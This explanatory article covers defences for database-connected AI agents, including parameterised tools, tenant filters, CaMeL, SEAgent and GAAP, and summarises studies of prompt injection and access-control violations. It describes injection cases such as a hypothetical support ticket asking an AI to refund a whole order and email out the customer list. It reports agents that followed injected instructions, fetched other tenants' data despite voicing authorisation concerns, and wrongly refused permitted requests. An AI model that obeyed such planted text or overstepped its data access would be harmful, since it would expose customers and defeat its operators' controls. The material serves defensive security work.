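The most permissive interface is a free-form tool, which runs whatever SQL the model writes. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists one called execute_sql. It accepts any valid statement, including those that change table structure or grant permissions, so only the account's permissions limit what the agent can do with it.

A parameterised tool contains a query that a developer wrote in advance, with gaps for the model to fill. *Tools*, part of Google's MCP Toolbox documentation, gives the example of a flight search in which the model supplies only an airline code and a flight number. As in any parameterised query, these values can't turn into commands. If the retailer's look-up tool took an order number this way, the agent couldn't use it to delete a table or read staff salaries, but it could still enter a stranger's order number.

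The strictest version takes the dangerous choice away from the model. The retailer's query might look like this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE order_number = $1 AND customer_id = $2
```

The model supplies the order number, and the server fills in the customer's identity from the token that the website issued when she logged in. Google calls the identity an authenticated parameter, and its server doesn't accept a value for it from the model. If a ticket leads the model to enter another customer's order number, the query finds no matching row.

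Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends this design for a chat agent that can read a shared table of all users' orders, a case almost identical to the retailer's. It warns that if the agent has a free-form tool, a malicious user can trick it into returning other people's orders, and that telling the agent to enforce the access rules usually isn't enough to prevent this.

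The design depends on knowing who wrote the ticket. A ticket filed on the website can carry the customer's login token, but an email can't, so the retailer might have to ask a customer who emails to log in before the agent looks anything up.

Parameterised tools can also reintroduce SQL injection. Google's toolbox offers "template parameters", which paste the model's text into the query, for example to let the model choose a table. Google prefers ordinary parameters and advises developers who use template parameters to restrict them to a list of allowed values.

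Microsoft's SQL MCP Server does not accept free-form SQL. It gives the agent seven general tools for tasks such as reading, creating and deleting records, and ordinary code turns each request into a query. Microsoft chose this design mainly for accuracy, because models make subtle errors in complex queries, which are the ones people most want help with. The server checks the role's permissions on every call. But its tools are on by default, including the one that deletes records, so the retailer would still have to decide which roles could delete an order and which rows each role could read.

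With fixed tools, an agent can answer only the questions that somebody anticipated. If a customer asks how much she has spent over the years, an agent with free-form SQL can write the query itself, but an agent with fixed tools needs a developer to add one that totals her orders. This limitation matters little for a support agent, whose tickets mostly raise the same few questions, and much more for an agent that helps analysts explore the data.

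### Free-form SQL with the rules in the prompt

A company that wants to keep free-form SQL might describe the access rules to the model and rely on it to write only permitted queries. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*. They took 53 databases from three existing benchmarks and invented roles for each, such as a sales analyst who may read sales figures but not employee records. The model received a question, a description of the database and the role's permissions. It had to write a query that stayed within those permissions, or refuse if no such query could answer the question.

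Every model broke the rules on all three benchmarks. GPT-5 did so in 2.6% of cases on the easiest benchmark and 17.8% on the hardest, which imitates the databases of large companies. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 4.9% and 13.3%. A small model trained to write SQL had violation rates of 49% to 82%. Violations were more common when the correct query combined more tables. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

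The benchmark mostly tests rules about columns, but the retailer's rule that each customer may see only her own orders is about rows. In a smaller test of row rules, with 298 pairs of questions and roles, GPT-5 broke the rule in 2.2% of cases and wrongly refused a permitted request in 9.2%.

Fei and colleagues also tried leaving the forbidden tables and columns out of the prompt. Violations by one DeepSeek model fell from 50% to 40%, but those by GPT-5-mini rose from 13% to 27%. In about two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations, it used only permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused. Such answers are more likely to be wrong than to leak anything. In the rest, the model asked for columns it hadn't seen, presumably by guessing their names. Training a small SQL model on examples of the rules cut its violations from 50% to under 6% on the easiest benchmark, but it then wrongly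 refused a fifth of all requests.

Fei and colleagues are concerned with what happens after the database rejects a query, when the user has an error message and no answer. They don't suggest replacing the database's own checks with a model that avoids forbidden queries. The retailer therefore has a reason to build tools that rarely produce such queries, and to keep the database's checks for when they do.

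### Checking the values the model supplies

Developers who use fixed tools often restrict only which tools the agent has. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three popular kits for building agents: LangChain (with LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let the developer limit the agent to certain tools or actions, but none checks by default whether the agent is allowed to use the values the model supplies. A payment tool that expects an account number will accept an attacker's, because it has the right format.

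Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this on a mock payment system. The test used a fixed output in place of a model that had followed an injected instruction. The output was a request to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change. The same request failed when a separate program checked the account against a list of verified ones. The operator has to write that list without any input from the model, because an injection that can change the account number in a request could otherwise change the list too.

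The checking program blocked all 48 forbidden requests in a prepared test, and 29 more from an attacking model that could read the program's reasons for refusing. An earlier version rejected any payment above a maximum but let through the special value "not a number", because that value is never greater than anything. The repaired version accepts an amount only if it is an ordinary number within the permitted range.

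Checks like these matter more if the retailer uses a cheap model, as companies with thousands of tickets a day often do. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the cheaper ones attempted the attacker's action in 60% of trials on average, and the flagship models in 19%.

The retailer can avoid some of these checks by removing the parameter they apply to. Its refund tool doesn't need a card number from the model, because the refund service can look up the card used for the order. The agent then can't send the correct $40 to another customer's card, whether by mistake or because it followed instructions in a ticket.

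### The stochastic deputy

Some services have a parameter for whose data the caller wants, and they check it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how this goes wrong with agents. It examines a commercial hotel-management system in which many hotels share one database. Each hotel is a tenant, meaning a customer whose records sit in the same tables as other customers' records. Most accounts cover only a few hotels, but a company that runs a portfolio of hotels may have one that covers many. Three of the study's authors work for the firm that operates the system.

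In the usual design, a request names a hotel, and the service checks that the caller's account covers it. This is safe with an ordinary program, because an attacker would have to alter the program's code or steal its password to change which hotel it names. But a sentence in an email or a guest's note may be enough to make an agent name a different hotel.

Baig and colleagues call such an agent a stochastic deputy, after Hardy's confused deputy. A deputy is stochastic if it meets three conditions:

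- It has authority over more than the current request needs, and it selects which part of that authority to use.
- Its selection comes from a process that doesn't guarantee a correct result, so the same input can lead to different selections.
- Instructions and data reach it through one channel, so an attacker who can place text where it reads can compete with the instructions of the person it works for.

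Hardy's compiler met only the first condition. Its programmers could have fixed it by making it track whose authority it used for each write. A language model can't do this reliably, and no number of successful tests can prove that it will.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) shows how the problem grows when several agents work together. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the job's read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can verify which agent is calling, but not that the request came from an email.

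Baig and colleagues express the damage as a formula. Let p be the account that the agent works for, E(p) the set of tenants that the account covers, and Rows(t) all the records of tenant t. If the model can name the tenant, the records within reach of a successful injection are:

**Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for all t in E(p)**

The symbol ⋃ means the union, or everything in any of the sets. If a manager's account covers 12 hotels and the agent is answering a question about one, an injected instruction can make the agent retrieve the records of all 12. The service's check won't stop this, because the account covers all of them.

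In the retailer's case, each customer corresponds to a hotel. The support agent's account covers every customer, so the union is the entire orders table. If the server limits each session to the customer who wrote the ticket, the union contains only that customer's orders.

### Five properties of the hotel system

Baig and colleagues built the hotel system's agent tools around five invariants, or properties that are meant to hold whatever the model does.

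1. No tool has a parameter that lets the model widen its access to another tenant. A tool for reservations takes dates and a status, but no hotel number.
2. The list of permitted hotels comes only from a token that the login system has signed. The server ignores any other claim about identity in the request.
3. Software below the tools adds the tenant filter to every query, so a developer who writes a new tool can't forget it.
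4. The filter applies to every table in the query that holds tenants' data, and not just the main one.
5. All results pass through a single function that masks personal details the agent doesn't need. It hides phone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to the year. It leaves guests' names, because a receptionist who asks who is arriving today needs them. No setting turns the masking off.

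An early version of the code that reads the signed token accepted digits from other alphabets and converted them to ordinary numbers, so two permissions that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same hotel. The current version accepts only the digits 0 to 9.

Even if an attacker controls every tool call the model makes, the results should contain only records of hotels that the account covers. This claim rests on a reasoned argument, not a formal proof. The argument assumes that every query goes through the filter, that the login system's records of who may see what are correct, that nothing changes the list of permitted hotels once the server has attached it to a database connection, and that no connection carries one user's list over to another user.

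### The experiment with three kinds of tool

To measure the effect of removing the parameter, Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight models or model settings: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the older GPT-5.4-mini, three versions of GPT-5.6 and two small open models. In each trial, the agent worked on a task for one hotel, using an account that covered three hotels. The researchers counted a leak whenever the server's log showed that the agent had received records from either of the other two.

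Some trials contained an obvious injection, either a fake system command or an instruction hidden in a guest's note. In others, the user asked for the same figures from another hotel for comparison. The table shows the results for these ordinary-sounding requests.

| Tool | Trials | Trials with a visible attempt to read another hotel | Reads of another hotel that the tool served |
|---|---|---|---|
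| Takes a hotel number and checks that the account covers it | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| The same, with a rule in the prompt against reading other hotels | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes no hotel number | 56 | 24 | 0 |

The 26 out of 26 result follows from the design, because the tool served any hotel that the account covered, and the account covered all three. The experiment was needed to find out how often the models would ask. Claude Opus 5 asked in all 18 of its trials, while the GPT-5.6 versions asked in none of their 15. Some agents raised a concern about authorisation and fetched the data anyway.

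The models ranked differently on the obvious injections. With the hotel parameter in place, Claude Opus 5 followed none of 26 and the GPT-5.6 versions none of 30, while GPT-5.4-mini followed 18 of 36 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27 of 36. One of the models that resisted every obvious attack still fetched another hotel's records every time it received a polite request for them. A retailer that chose a model for its resistance to injection would learn little about how it handles plausible requests.

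Whether these 26 reads were leaks is debatable. A manager whose account covers three hotels might have a good reason to compare them. The same request is dangerous if it comes from someone else, or if the session was meant to cover only one hotel, and the agent can't tell from the wording which situation it is in. Removing the parameter also blocks legitimate comparisons, so the company would need to provide a separate tool for them or a session with wider access.

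The prompt rule looks as good as the missing parameter in this table, but the evidence for it is weaker. There were no leaks in 33 trials with the rule, but the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends to 10%. Fifteen of those trials used GPT-5.6 versions that hadn't asked for another hotel even without the rule, so the best evidence for it is Claude's drop from 18 requests in 18 trials to none in 18. No trials tested the rule on Gemini or GPT-5.4-mini, which had followed the most injections.

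The tool without the parameter never served another hotel's records, either in these trials or in those with obvious injections. The 24 visible attempts with this tool are a minimum, because a model that reaches it through MCP has no valid way to specify a hotel, so an intention to request another hotel's records leaves no trace. Twelve of the 56 trials still leaked because the test set-up allowed the agent's scope to be changed. A real system has to protect the scope cryptographically.

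The samples are small, with only four trials for each of the two open models, and the differences between models may change with the next release. But the main result for the missing parameter doesn't depend on sample size, since it comes from what the tool lets the agent request.

In the experiment, the hotel system's tool without a hotel number covered one hotel, but the full design guarantees only that an agent stays within the hotels its account covers, which is the same union as in the formula. If a tool has to work on one of several permitted hotels, the agent picks the hotel in an earlier step, so the model again makes the choice. To shrink the union, the company would have to issue each session a credential for just the hotel concerned. A similar restriction is easier for the retailer, because each ticket normally comes from one customer.

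### Filtering in the database or in application code

The filter that limits each query to the right tenant can be part of the database or part of the company's own software.

Many databases can do it with row-level security. An administrator writes a policy for a table, and the database applies it to every query. According to PostgreSQL, a policy can set one rule for the rows a user may see and another for the rows the user may change. Documentation from pgEdge, a company that sells PostgreSQL software, describes a policy for use with an agent that compares each order's tenant number with a setting on the current connection. The MCP server has to fill in that setting from the logged-in user's identity before running a query. If the retailer used the customer's number in the same way, even a query for all orders would return only hers.

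Superusers and accounts with a special bypass attribute are always exempt from these policies. A table's owner is normally exempt too, unless the owner has chosen to be bound by them. The Supabase demonstration succeeded because the agent used an exempt account. The retailer should therefore give the agent an account that neither owns the orders table nor has any exemption. A flaw in the database can also expose hidden rows. Bytebase, which sells database-management tools, describes one in PostgreSQL, fixed in 2019, that let users see samples of those rows through the statistics the database keeps for planning queries.

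Row-level security of this kind doesn't make a free-form SQL tool safe, because the policy relies on a connection setting that an account can change with an ordinary command. SQL Server, Microsoft's database, can lock the setting until the connection closes. A parameterised tool avoids the problem by not letting the model write commands.

The hotel system uses MySQL, which has no row-level security, so Baig and colleagues designed a substitute based on views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. The agent's account can read only views that include the tenant filter and has no access to the underlying tables. Like the PostgreSQL example, this relies on a value that the account could change.

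Installing the views requires a change to the production database that the company hadn't yet approved, so the deployed system filters in application code. A single module builds all the queries and always adds the filter. If a developer passes it a handwritten query, the program stops with an error.

| | Filter in the database | Filter in application code |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent's account can read | Only rows that pass the filter | Every row of every tenant |
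| Changes to the production database | Policies or views for each table | None |
| A developer forgets the filter | The database applies it anyway | The program stops with an error |
| Code bypasses the normal route | The database returns an error | The code gets every tenant's data |

The last row matters most. Both arrangements prevent the common mistake of leaving out the filter, but if somebody later adds a reporting script that connects separately through the same account, only the database's filter will stop it from reading everything. Baig and colleagues analysed the server's code and found that none of its tools bypassed the module. That finding applies to the version they examined, so the company would have to repeat the analysis whenever the code changed.

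They also tested the deployed system with one real account. Queries on every table available to the agent returned no records from hotels outside that account. The login check rejected all seven kinds of missing, expired or forged credentials they tried. They tested the views only on a local copy of the database, so nobody has yet shown how well the stronger arrangement works in production.

A company can also combine the two kinds of protection with others. Mondal's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* describes an analytics agent at the company PAR with three independent layers, which sign each request cryptographically, check what it means and isolate each tenant's data in code. As in the hotel system, the aim is to keep tenants apart even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

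### Filters that miss a joined table

A filter on one table doesn't automatically cover the other tables that a query combines with it. Suppose an agent asks for a hotel's reservations along with each guest's contact details. The database finds the reservations in one table and uses the guest number in each to fetch a row from another, an operation called a join. If the filter checks only that the reservation belongs to the right hotel, the query can return a guest record that belongs to a different hotel.

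This was common in the hotel system, because hotels shared a register of guests. When a returning guest booked at a second hotel, the new reservation could point to a record that the first hotel had created. Baig and colleagues checked the links between tables throughout the database and found that about two fifths crossed from one hotel to another at least once. The worst link crossed in 15.72% of rows, and every one of these records that they inspected contained a name and a phone number. Another link from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so a company can't estimate its own exposure from these figures and has to check its own tables.

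The retailer could have the same problem with gifts. If a customer once sent a lamp to a friend, her order might point to an address record that belongs to the friend's account. A look-up tool that filters orders but not addresses could then give her the friend's current phone number.

The hotel system's query builder now requires a developer to declare each join, and it adds the tenant filter to the joined table as well. The audit log now lists every table in a query. It used to name only the main table, so a query that leaked guest records would have looked like a normal lookup of reservations.

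Filters can also hide too much. In one heavily used table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel number, so the filter excluded them for everybody. No data leaks, but an agent that adds up the remaining rows may report a total that is far too low.

### What filtering costs

A tenant filter runs with every query, so a slow one affects everything the agent does. Databases normally find a tenant's rows through an index, a sorted list that leads straight to the rows with a given value. This is simple when an account covers one hotel. When it covers several, the obvious protected filter uses a function to check each row's hotel against a list of permitted hotels. This is slow because the index is sorted by hotel number, not by the function's result, so the database has to read the whole index.

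Baig and colleagues ran a query with this kind of filter, with three permitted hotels, on the largest indexed table they tested, and it took 5.8 seconds. They then had the database treat the list of permitted hotels as a small table and join it to the data, so that it could look up each hotel in the index. This cut the time to 0.1 seconds, making the query 57 times faster. The improvement requires an index on the hotel number, which about a fifth of the tables available to the agent didn't have.

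The deployed application code avoids the slow function by writing the hotel numbers directly into each query, but its query was slow for another reason. With three hotels, it took 452 milliseconds, compared with 65 for a query that only filtered by hotel. Excluding rows that staff had deleted accounted for 346 of the extra 387 milliseconds. Like many business systems, this one keeps deleted rows and marks them as deleted. The database could find a hotel's rows through an index, but then had to fetch each row to check for the mark.

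The delay also jumped as accounts grew. A query took about 1.1 seconds for an account with 10 hotels and 10 seconds for one with 15. Between those sizes, the database switched from the index of hotels to an index of deletion marks, which made it read far more rows. The views, which gave stronger protection, didn't have this jump and took 1.5 seconds with 20 hotels, so in this system they were also faster for large accounts.

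Baig and colleagues attribute both the extra delay and the jump to the lack of a combined index on the hotel number and the deletion mark. They couldn't test this by adding the index because they were measuring on a read-only replica. If they are right, much of the slowdown that seems to come from keeping tenants apart comes from lacking an index that nobody had needed before.

Opening a new database connection for every request added another 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical filtered query. The system does this so that no request can inherit the previous user's list of hotels, although reusing connections would be much faster. The test connections ran over a private network link that added its own delays, so a server next to its database would lose less time.

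These times come from a single system, and the point at which the delay jumps depends on its tables and indexes. The researchers also didn't measure how long a whole request takes, including the time the model takes. An extra half second may hardly matter to a customer waiting for a written reply, but 10 seconds for each of several look-ups would matter.

### Misuse within the permitted scope

A narrow interface doesn't stop an agent from misusing the data it is allowed to reach. In the hotel system, an agent whose account covers three hotels can still answer a question about one hotel with figures from another. The error wouldn't show up in the audit log, which records the tables a query used but not which hotel it was for.

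Permitted data can also reveal forbidden data. Fei and colleagues give the example of a role that is not allowed to see salaries but can see hourly wages and hours worked. A query for those two columns breaks no rule, but multiplying them gives the salary.

Refunds are harder for the retailer to limit. If a customer bought two $40 lamps and one arrived broken, a tool that accepts any amount up to what the customer paid will accept an $80 refund. The retailer could remove the amount from the tool and let the model supply only the order number and the items that arrived broken. The refund service would then look up each item's price and the card to repay, so a request listing one broken lamp would always produce a $40 refund to the right card. But the model could still list both lamps if it misread the complaint or the customer lied, and the orders table doesn't show how many arrived broken.

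## How can text in the database be kept from steering the agent?

Even the narrowest refund tool relies on the model to decide which items arrived broken, and the model decides after reading what the customer wrote. A retailer's database contains a lot of text from outsiders, such as tickets, delivery notes, gift messages and product reviews. Permissions and filters determine which rows the agent can read, but they don't make the text in those rows safe. In the Supabase demonstration, the attack came from a ticket the agent was supposed to read.

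Inside the reasoning engine, the retailer can also separate the component that reads outside text from the one that picks actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action after an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with the current kind of language model, so their designs limit what an agent can do.

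Suppose ticket 881, the complaint about the broken lamp, also contains two sentences addressed to AI systems, one requesting a refund of the whole order and the other requesting that the retailer's customer list be emailed to an outside address. The agent has tools for reading tickets, looking up orders and customers, issuing refunds and sending email. The retailer has given it a standing instruction to refund items that arrived broken and write to the customer. The designs below all need a trusted instruction like this one, because if the harness presented the ticket itself as the instruction, the attacker would control the agent's plan.

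### Planning before reading

In the plan-then-execute design, the model commits to a list of actions before it sees the ticket.

1. The harness gives the model the retailer's instruction and the list of tools.
2. The model writes a plan: read the ticket, look up the order, refund the broken items, email the customer.
3. The harness locks the plan and runs the first two steps.
4. The model reads the ticket and the order, then fills in the details of the refund and the email.

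The request for the customer list fails because no step in the plan fetches that list. The request for a full refund can succeed because the plan includes a refund and the model that picks the items has read the ticket. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step to that plan, but it can change the email's contents.

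The protection also depends on what the planned tools can do. An agent that has committed to only two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them, could still find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

A stricter design lets the model choose from a few fixed actions and never shows it the results. A support chatbot of this kind can send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings. Text in the database can't influence the model, because the model never reads any. However, the chatbot also can't do tasks that require reading that text, such as assessing a complaint about a lamp.

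### Two models, one of them without tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. Only the privileged model can call tools, and it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text instead, and ordinary software called the orchestrator passes values between the two.

1. The privileged model asks for ticket 881. The orchestrator fetches it and stores it under the name TICKET, and the privileged model sees only the name.
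2. The privileged model asks for the order in the same way, and the orchestrator stores it as ORDER.
3. The privileged model has the quarantined model work out which items in ORDER the customer reports as broken. The orchestrator stores the answer as BROKEN.
4. The privileged model requests a refund for BROKEN. The orchestrator replaces the name with the actual item numbers and calls the refund tool.

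The quarantined model may well follow the injected sentences, but it can't send an email or fetch the customer list. The orchestrator can also reject any answer that isn't a list of item numbers from this order. The worst remaining outcome is a wrong list, which might still get the attacker $80 for one broken lamp.

Free text is harder to restrict. If the quarantined model drafts the reply to the customer, an injected instruction can make it include any private data it was given, or add text meant to mislead the next person or agent who reads the reply. The model should therefore receive only the ticket it is answering and the related order. Using a fresh copy of the model for each ticket also keeps a hostile ticket from affecting how the agent handles the others.

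In one case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture retailer's chatbot, where the customer's message is itself the request. They suggest that the harness turn the message into a specific query, then delete the message from the prompt before the model writes its answer. That way, a customer who hides a demand for a discount in a request for a price can't influence how the model presents the offer.

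### Code that handles data no model reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops the two-model design further. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program before any tool runs. A simplified program for the ticket might look like this:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(881)
order  = look_up_order(ticket.order_number)
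broken = quarantined_model("Which items arrived broken?", ticket, order.items)
refund(order, broken)
send_email(order.customer_email, "We have refunded: " + broken)
```

Only the third line uses a model. The program copies the customer's email address straight from the order to the email tool, so no model can change it. A program can also have branches, such as asking for a photo if the complaint is unclear. Hostile text may then affect which branch runs, but it can't add a branch.

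Some database work doesn't need a model to read any data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a database agent that answers questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. It writes an SQL query and Python code to analyse the results and draw a chart. In the protected version, the query results go only to the Python code, which processes a hostile sentence in a product review as a string of characters, not as an instruction.

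The drawback is that the model can't read the results and try another query if they don't answer the question. It can still write a single query and chart the results as before. The Python code also needs a sandbox, because the person asking the question may be hostile too. The chart can disclose anything the query fetches. The retailer could use this design to count last month's returns by product, but not to handle ticket 881, because a person or a model has to read the complaint to find out what broke.

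### Labels that follow each value

Fixing the program in advance doesn't stop an attacker's value from reaching a permitted tool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access.

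CaMeL can also label each value with where it came from and who may see it, a technique called information flow control. When the program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both. Before each tool call, the program's interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policies. For example, the retailer could allow only its staff and the customer who placed an order to see that order. The interpreter would then block the program from emailing another customer's address to the customer with the broken lamp, regardless of what the models had produced.

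Labels are less useful for the refund. The list of broken items comes from the ticket, so it is labelled as the customer's text. A policy against basing refunds on such text would block both the $80 refund and the correct $40 refund, which depends on the same ticket. In the smart home, a rule against using IDs from messages would have blocked the owner's request as well as the attack. The operator therefore has to allow some actions based on untrusted text, perhaps up to a certain amount or with a person's approval.

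CaMeL's labels also miss some of the ways text can affect a value. Suppose a program marks a ticket as routine and changes the mark only if the ticket's text mentions an injury. Even an unchanged mark depends on the text, but the interpreter may still treat it as trusted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this flaw in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and their extension of CaMeL inherits it.

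### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem before CaMeL. Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with 35 attacker goals.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that a main agent delegates work to specialised ones, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL protecting each agent separately. GPT-4.1 improved the most, from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so for that model the benchmark shows the drawbacks of the protection but no benefit. The researchers warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attackers who adapted their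 methods in a large public competition had some success against every frontier model tested.

*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of using a fixed set. The generated attacks worked 34.7% of the time on unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 5% of the time on every model that CaMeL protected.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that contained no attacks. It reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued as normal. A support agent could similarly refund an item from the wrong order.

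One of these researchers also helped create CaMeL. The team tested it without label policies because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. Their figures therefore measure the protection from fixing the program in advance. Real policies would probably block more attacks, but also more legitimate work.

### When one agent passes the text to another

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in these tests all did so when one agent gave work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this happens. A user asks the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. One agent queries the database, another sends messages, and a third coordinates them. CaMeL protects all three. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

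The database agent and the coordinator keep to their programs because their privileged models never see the planted text. But the coordinator's program puts the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the whole request as a trusted instruction, so its privileged model reads the planted text in the summary and writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the attacker.

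Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem can occur in any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data. They assume that users can ask for anything the tools allow, so some request will lead one agent to put untrusted data into another agent's instructions. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but it scored another 3.2 percentage points lower on average on the maintenance tasks.

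To locate such failures, the survey by Jing and colleagues defines boundaries between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, the agent and the execution of its actions, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment. Text can cross a boundary safely as long as it doesn't gain more trust or authority than the system's rules allow. The survey classifies a failure by the first boundary where text gains too much, and treats later damage as the spread of that failure.

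By this rule, the applicant attack begins between the coordinator and the messaging agent, and the email to the attacker is a consequence. Ticket 881 is more like the emails and retrieved documents that the survey places at the boundary with the environment. In an unprotected agent, the failure occurs when the model treats the ticket as an instruction, before it calls any tool. Two-model designs protect the boundary with the environment. Other systems let the model that chooses actions read the text, and these systems try to prevent harm when the model calls a tool.

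### Mandatory access control

In mandatory access control, a central set of rules governs every program, and no program can exempt itself. SEAgent, a system Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, applies this idea to agents. The operator labels each tool in advance by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trusted or personal. Agents and document stores get simpler labels. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information flows among the tools, agents and document stores. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths.

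One of SEAgent's rules blocks a call to any tool above low sensitivity if untrusted text from a document store could have influenced the call. If the retailer labelled its tickets as untrusted, this rule would stop ticket 881 from triggering a refund or sending the customer list, but it would also stop every other ticket from triggering a refund. SEAgent labels whole tools and stores, not individual values, so it can't allow a refund on the grounds that the price and the card came from a reliable table. The retailer could change the rule to require staff approval instead of blocking the call, but staff would then have to review every refund. If the retailer forgot to label the tickets as untrusted, SEAgent would probably let ticket 881's refund through, because it allows anything that no rule forbids.

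On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured its usefulness on a different benchmark with 214 tasks. SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, but about eight percentage points worse on tasks that needed two. In another version of the test, with its memory component turned on, SEAgent scored 50% on the two-tool tasks, while the unprotected agent scored 74%. In a test with several agents, checking the rules took less than 0.01 seconds per task, but the researchers simulated the tools and didn't enforce any rules.

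The attacks and the ordinary tasks came from different benchmarks, so these results are weak evidence about jobs in which an agent has to act on text from outsiders. SEAgent blocked only two legitimate tasks, and in both the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to save a health record or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would remove the protection against text that an attacker could easily plant there.

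### An execution environment for private data

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, April 2026) presents GAAP, which protects only the confidentiality of private data. GAAP is designed for personal assistants that book flights or send email. Its design allows for an attacker who controls the model, the prompt and some of the outside services.

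1. The model writes a program in a small language made for this purpose.
2. GAAP runs the program and labels every piece of private data with its name or source, such as "date of birth" or the path of a file.
3. Before a tool call, GAAP works out which outside party would receive which data, and checks whether the user has already allowed it.
4. If there is no earlier decision, GAAP asks the user and can save the answer for next time.
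5. GAAP logs what each party has received. If that party later returns data to the agent, GAAP assumes that the response may contain anything on the log, unless a description of the tool rules this out.

GAAP's labels also cover the indirect influence that CaMeL can miss. If private data determines which branch of a program runs, GAAP labels everything in that branch.

With ticket 881, GAAP would block the email containing the customer list unless somebody had approved that recipient. It wouldn't stop the $80 refund, because the refund doesn't disclose anything new. The retailer would also have to decide who answers GAAP's approval requests. A personal assistant can ask the person whose data it holds, but a support agent holds the data of thousands of customers, so staff would have to decide for them.

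Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked every disclosure. Two other defences each failed against five of the seven attacks on at least some tasks. One used a second model to judge each tool call, and the other used a model to write the rules. An agent using GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent, though in these runs the researchers assumed that the user approved every request.

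GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent, and running two benchmarks cost $80.78 instead of $28.25. Much of the extra cost came from planning for situations that never arose. Customers would notice a three-minute delay in a live chat, but not when waiting for an email.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Suppose the customer writes that the lamp was a replacement for one in an earlier order, which had also arrived broken. The agent now needs to look up a second order, but it learns this only from the ticket. A program written in advance may not include that step. If the agent adds the step because of the text, it is letting the text steer it, which these designs are meant to prevent.

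Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, which favours defences that never change the plan. They wrote 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks that all require a change of plan. Some of the text in these tasks contains helpful instructions, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o, an older model.

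| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text in the prompt | 55% | 28% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 10% | 2% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that seem unnecessary at the start | 8% | 4% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks proposed changes to the plan | 30% | 1% |
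| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program at the start | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Its perfect record against attacks therefore means little here, since an agent that does nothing can't do harm. The benchmark is deliberately extreme in that every task requires a change of plan. If most of the retailer's tickets fit a few standard programs, CaMeL would do much better on them, and staff could handle the rest.

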